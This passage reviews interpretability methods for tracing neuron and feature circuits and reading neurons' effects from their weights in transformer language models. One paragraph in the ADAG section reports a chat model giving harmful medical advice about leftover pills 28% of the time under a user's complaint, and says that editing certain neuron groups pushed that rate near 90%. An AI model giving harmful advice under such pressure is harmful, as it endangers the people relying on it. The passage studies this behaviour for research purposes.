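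One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another uses each description to predict the group's contributions. Each description is scored by how closely these predictions match the true contributions. On eight hand-assembled groups from the Texas circuit, the automatic descriptions were about as good as a human expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the system had the advantage of choosing the best of 20 attempts.

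When ADAG traced the Dallas question again, nobody had to pick out the neurons. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero hardly changed this, but a few had large effects:

| Group set to zero (ADAG's label) | Most likely answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
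| not [southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

In the first result, as with L23/N8079, the model outputs the state instead of its capital. The neurons in the third group suppress the answer, so removing them slightly raises its probability.

The same approach can explain less clear-cut behaviour. In response to one prompt about leftover pills, which included a complaint about "ridiculous" advice, the chat model gave harmful medical advice 28% of the time. ADAG found a group of 13 neurons, active on "pills", that made safe answers more likely. Setting their activations to zero raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, though it also made a fifth of the answers incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, active on "ridiculous", raised the rate to 90%.

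Tracing has also become fast enough for large sets of prompts. *ADAG* reports that tracing the 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four graphics processors.

### Tracing over learned features

Many researchers trace circuits over features instead of neurons, because so many neurons are polysemantic. Features are units that a separate network learns from the model's activations. One such network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a vector, such as a layer's output, as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Another, a transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, also with only a few features active at a time, so it can take the layer's place.

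In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph with nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. They calculate edges in a similar way to those between neurons, multiplying a feature's activation by a virtual weight, with the attention weights and normalisation scales frozen. Anthropic has released an open-source library for finding such circuits.

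The main drawback is that features only approximate the model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best one for the small model had 10 million features and an error of 11.5%. When features replaced all the MLP layers of the small model, it gave the same top word as before on only half the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model got the next word wrong or where the word was easy for it to predict.

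For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as error nodes, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. But an error node has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. The graph's mechanisms may also differ from the model's own. When the researchers changed features, the effects one layer later were similar to the graph's predictions, but the differences grew over further layers.

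Features can also make a circuit look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed seven features for Copenhagen activating each other in turn. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. The resulting circuit is much easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer.

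Neurons have neither problem, since they are part of the model itself. They also need no extra training, whereas a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable effort to train before anyone can trace a circuit with it. In the agreement tests, Arora and colleagues found that RelP circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features at the same faithfulness.

Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite, with features clearly ahead of neurons on every measure. However, they selected neurons by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would trace neurons with the same gradient method as features. The two groups' measures also differ. The agreement tests count how many units a circuit needs, while some measures in *Circuit Tracing* assess how easily a language model can interpret each unit, so a neuron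 circuit can be as small as a feature circuit and still be harder to understand.

Both kinds of graph are large. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The neuron graph is better for finding out what the model's own components do on a prompt, because any error in it comes from the tracing method, not from a substitute model. Features are more useful for identifying concepts, provided someone checks the result on the original model.

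### Training models with fewer connections

A third approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

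The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, and just two of its nodes are neurons, both in the first MLP layer. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The head's output then raises the logit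 of the matching mark.

Understanding a circuit this fully lets researchers predict mistakes. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average, and the model did start to close nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

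*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable ones. They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using linear maps called bridges to translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used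 small, four-layer models.

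## How far can a neuron's effect be read from the weights alone?

Ablation, patching and circuit tracing use particular prompts, so their results may not hold for other prompts. A neuron's weights are the same on every input, so reading its effect from them would need no test data. How well this works depends on how much later layers change the neuron's output, how many concepts the neuron mixes, and how many of its large weights serve any purpose.

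Working from the weights alone would have the advantage of needing no test data. A neuron's response to a "for" loop, for example, varies with the variable names, the nesting and the surrounding code. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that any measurement of this response is therefore an average over prompts that somebody chose. Handwritten templates fix these details arbitrarily, and samples of real code leave them uncontrolled. A dot product between two weight vectors requires no prompts, but it can't show how often the neuron is active, so a full account of the neuron's effect always needs some text.

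### What later layers do to an early neuron's output

A neuron's logit effect gives its direct effect exactly, once we know its activation and the normalisation scale. For an early neuron, though, the direct effect may be only a small part of the total. The logit lens has a similar weakness. If h is the residual stream after some layer, then

final stream = h + sum of the later layers' outputs

and the logit lens sets that sum to zero.

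*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes two problems with applying the unembedding directly to an earlier layer. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every text, leaving it out distorts every reading in the same way. The directions that represent a concept can also change from layer to layer, and the unembedding fits only those of the last layer.

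Belrose and colleagues measured the distortion by averaging the lens's probability for each token over many texts and comparing the averages with the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same comparison between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, gives only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input word in more than half the layers.

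The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible, without changing the model. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. A matrix trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well in neighbouring layers, so the representation seems to change gradually from layer to layer.

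The tuned lens decodes the stream, but the same matrix can be applied to a neuron's output weights. Adding ao to h adds aAo to the logit lens's input, so the neuron's corrected logit effect on token t is

vₜ · (A o)

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the vector for " Paris" is (1, 0), and a neuron's output weights are (0, 1). The neuron's ordinary logit effect on " Paris" is zero. If A turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 0.6), the corrected effect is 0.8.

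This number no longer comes from the model's weights alone, because A is trained on text. It also isn't necessarily a causal effect, since a direction can help predict a word just because it tends to occur with other directions that promote the word. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model too, but they tested directions in the stream, not single neurons.

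The Jacobian lens measures the effect of later layers instead of fitting a matrix to the model's predictions. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculated how a small change to the stream at one layer changes the final stream at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

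J = average of ∂(final stream) / ∂(stream at this layer)

For a neuron, vₜ · (J o) would therefore combine direct and indirect effects, though only for small changes. The average would hide effects that vary with the text, such as those that depend on whether another neuron crosses its threshold. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens produced meaningful words in middle layers, but its readings were mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model.

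GPT-2 may not need such a correction. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a small test by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens ranked GPT-2 Small's own next word higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens also did better on words further ahead. However, the test fitted the Jacobian lens to at most 150 passages. Belrose and colleagues also describe the logit lens as working reasonably well on GPT-2, so early results on GPT-2 are a poor guide to other models.

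The best evidence on where projection works for neurons' own output weights comes from kurtosis, which is high for neurons that act strongly on a few tokens, such as prediction neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis in OLMo 2 7B was near zero at the start of training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle layers (about 15 to 20) and the final layers. Other model families showed a similar pattern. An early-layer neuron with low kurtosis may still be important, but a list of its top words is unlikely to show why.

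### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Even in later layers, a polysemantic neuron's top words can be hard to interpret because they come from several concepts at once. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate these concepts without running the model. It searches near the neuron's weights for directions that each affect a small set of tokens. The researchers call these directions vocabulary channels.

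The search relies on high kurtosis as a sign that a direction represents a single concept. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The typical single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

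loss = −λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

Here K(v) is the kurtosis of v's dot products with all the tokens' unembedding vectors, minus 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalizes moving away from w, since otherwise the search could end at a direction unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of ten animal words and ten music words, in a vocabulary of 1,000, and leaves the other words unchanged. Its K is 45. If the neuron is the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each group, the animal direction has a K of 95, but its cosine with the neuron is only 0.71. Moving all the way to the animal direction improves the first term by 0.74λ and adds a penalty of 0.29, so the move improves the total score only if λ is above about 0.4. The search can also stop somewhere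 between the neuron and the animal direction. Avrahamy and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that higher values gave more distinct channels but captured less of the neuron.

After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out most in it, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and searches again. It does this 50 times per weight vector. Without masking, 20 searches mostly found the same direction and together explained 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. ROTATE also masks known "glitch tokens" from the start, which rarely appeared in training and have extreme vectors that would otherwise attract the search. Processing a whole layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes less than seven hours on one graphics processor.

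Channels help explain the behavior of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a gated neuron whose gate weights have one channel for "until" and another for "negative". In "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city…", the gate opens but the reading from the input weights is negative, so the activation is −4.53. The output weights point away from "wasn't", "until" and "wait", so this negative activation promotes those words. In code and mathematics with plus and minus signs, the gate and input readings are both positive, and the neuron promotes "positive" and "negative".

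### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

To test the channels of the gate weights, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel and then write 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. They counted a channel as faithful if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the matching sentences. For comparison, they decomposed the same weights using features from sparse autoencoders.

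| Model and layer | Faithful channels | Best autoencoder baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every case, but more than half of its channels failed in Gemma, and about half failed in layers 4 and 8 of Llama. A much simpler method, which splits the neuron's ranked tokens into consecutive groups of 50, scored only 0.10 on a small sample of Gemma neurons. A ranked list of tokens is evidently not enough to separate a neuron's concepts.

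Removing a channel from the gate weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts that best matched that channel, but barely changed it on other texts. Output-weight channels need a different test, because the neuron writes all of them at once whenever it is active. Avrahamy and colleagues multiplied the output weights by up to 400, inserted them into the model in place of a token's vector, and prompted the model to repeat the "word". Removing a channel reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the answers by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14% to 24% on average, though with wide variation.

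The channels are therefore largely separate, but this test doesn't show how the neuron affects a prediction in its usual place in the model. The neuron also may not directly promote a channel's top words. In a sample of gate weights from Gemma, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. This shows that channels reveal concepts that the plain list hides. But a neuron's direct contribution to a logit depends on its whole output vector, so if the top tokens of output channels rank similarly low, the neuron may directly promote many of them very little, or not at all.

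Channels can also help describe a neuron as a whole. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of 50 channels for each of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with descriptions based on the texts that activate each neuron most. Another language model judged which description better explained a given activation. Overall, ROTATE's channel-based descriptions won two to three times as often as the alternatives. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, they won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest alternative, which used only top-activating texts. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with descriptions that combined activating texts with the neuron's top words.

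The language model that wrote these descriptions was given activating texts as well as each channel's top tokens, so the descriptions don't rely on the weights alone. ROTATE looks only for directions that line up with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it would miss neurons that regulate confidence or track position, so entropy neurons are outside its scope.

### Large weights that serve no purpose

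A model represents far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5 even if the concepts are unrelated. As a result, two components can have a large virtual weight between them that is useless or even harmful, which researchers call an interference weight.

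In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They studied tokens and transcoder features instead of raw neurons. Their model has no normalisation, so the virtual weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens are fixed products of matrices. There are 331 million of these virtual weights, over 100 times the number of model parameters.

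In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. If each virtual weight could be trained separately, nothing would push this one to be large. But all the virtual weights from tokens to logits pass through the same 256-dimensional stream, so changing one also changes others.

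### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to tell such weights apart from useful ones. The first, effectiveness, estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to each logit, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its output probability. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The variance is zero for a weight that adds the same amount to every logit, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

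If the weight affects only one token, with probability p, and contributes c to its logit, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × average of c² p(1 − p)

A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002 on that text. A weight that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 10,000 times greater. In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

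Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight that affects one token, the change on a given text is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)), plus c if that token comes next

When c is positive, the logarithm is negative, so the weight can help only if its token sometimes comes next. "utions" never follows "IN", so its weight is harmful on every text where it has an effect.

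### Size is an unreliable guide

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. When they sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list, and "T" and "E", which often follow "IN", came first and second. Sorting made little difference for a feature that responds to Chinese text, because its largest weights already promoted pieces of Chinese characters. A feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and most of those weights were ineffective or harmful.

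Another feature, strongly active only on line breaks in repeated blocks of code, shows that the negative weights can be the useful ones. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, but position information arriving through attention almost cancels their effect, so someone who looked only at those weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small. Attention provides the input that activates the feature, and strongly negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on them.

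Turner and colleagues removed the model's weights from least to most effective to see how many it needed. The loss started at 3.38. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

Even so, there are too many helpful weights to read them all. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Tens of per cent were helpful even after excluding weights whose effect could be noise. At that rate, a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

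Most of the benefit comes from a much smaller group, though. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% account for 99%. They added up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage. In the sample, the combined harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the combined benefit from helpful ones.

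### What carries over to neurons

The "IN" example involves only tokens and logits, so it holds whether we study neurons or features. Its cause, a residual stream with too few dimensions, also affects neurons, so some of their large logit effects and virtual weights are probably interference too.

The effectiveness formula also extends to neurons. If e is a neuron's logit effect on a token, a its activation and s the final normalisation scale, the direct contribution is c = ae / s, so

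effectiveness = ½ × average of (ae / s)² p(1 − p)

A neuron could therefore have a rare token at the top of its list but hardly ever affect it, because the token is never plausible when the neuron is active. This might explain some of the rare words and fragments that Geva and colleagues' students could not fit into a pattern, though nobody has tested this explanation on those neurons.

The percentages are less likely to carry over to neurons in larger models, because neurons are more polysemantic than transcoder features, and larger models have normalisation and many layers through which a neuron can act. The strongest evidence of interference in a large model is indirect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens.

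Turner and colleagues say that large virtual weights are not inherently misleading, because they describe a real part of the model's computation. They also advise caution in reading circuits from them. The weight from "IN" to "utions" correctly gives the amount that "IN" adds to that logit, but it would be wrong to infer that the model has learned to predict "utions" after "IN". For someone mapping a circuit, the warning matters more, because a circuit diagram is supposed to show which connections are useful, and a weight's size alone isn't enough to identify them.

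Both measures need text, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to calculate effectiveness and a billion to estimate the helpfulness of their sampled weights. They don't expect either measure to scale well to the largest models.

### Cheaper checks

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a check that needs no collection of texts. Their method, WeightLens, describes transcoder features using only connections that are much stronger than the rest. In GPT-2, for instance, the cutoff for connections to tokens is four standard deviations. WeightLens then runs each candidate input token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were at least as good as those from methods that use large datasets.

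The check doesn't work for features that depend on context, because no single token reliably activates them. There is also no equivalent check for the words a feature promotes, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat as optional and possibly noisy. A size cutoff alone wouldn't solve this, because in the "IN" example, any cutoff low enough to keep the helpful weight to "E" would also keep the larger, harmful weight to "utions".

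The choice of unit matters as well as the method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a single weight in an MLP matrix has a simple explanation. The researchers set the weight to zero, had a language model write a rule describing where the predictions changed, and tested the rule on new text. The rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss while covering at most half of all positions.

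| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

The low figures for ordinary models make sense, since single coordinates of their residual stream have no special meaning. Single weights in these models also rarely had much effect on the loss, so there was less for a rule to explain.
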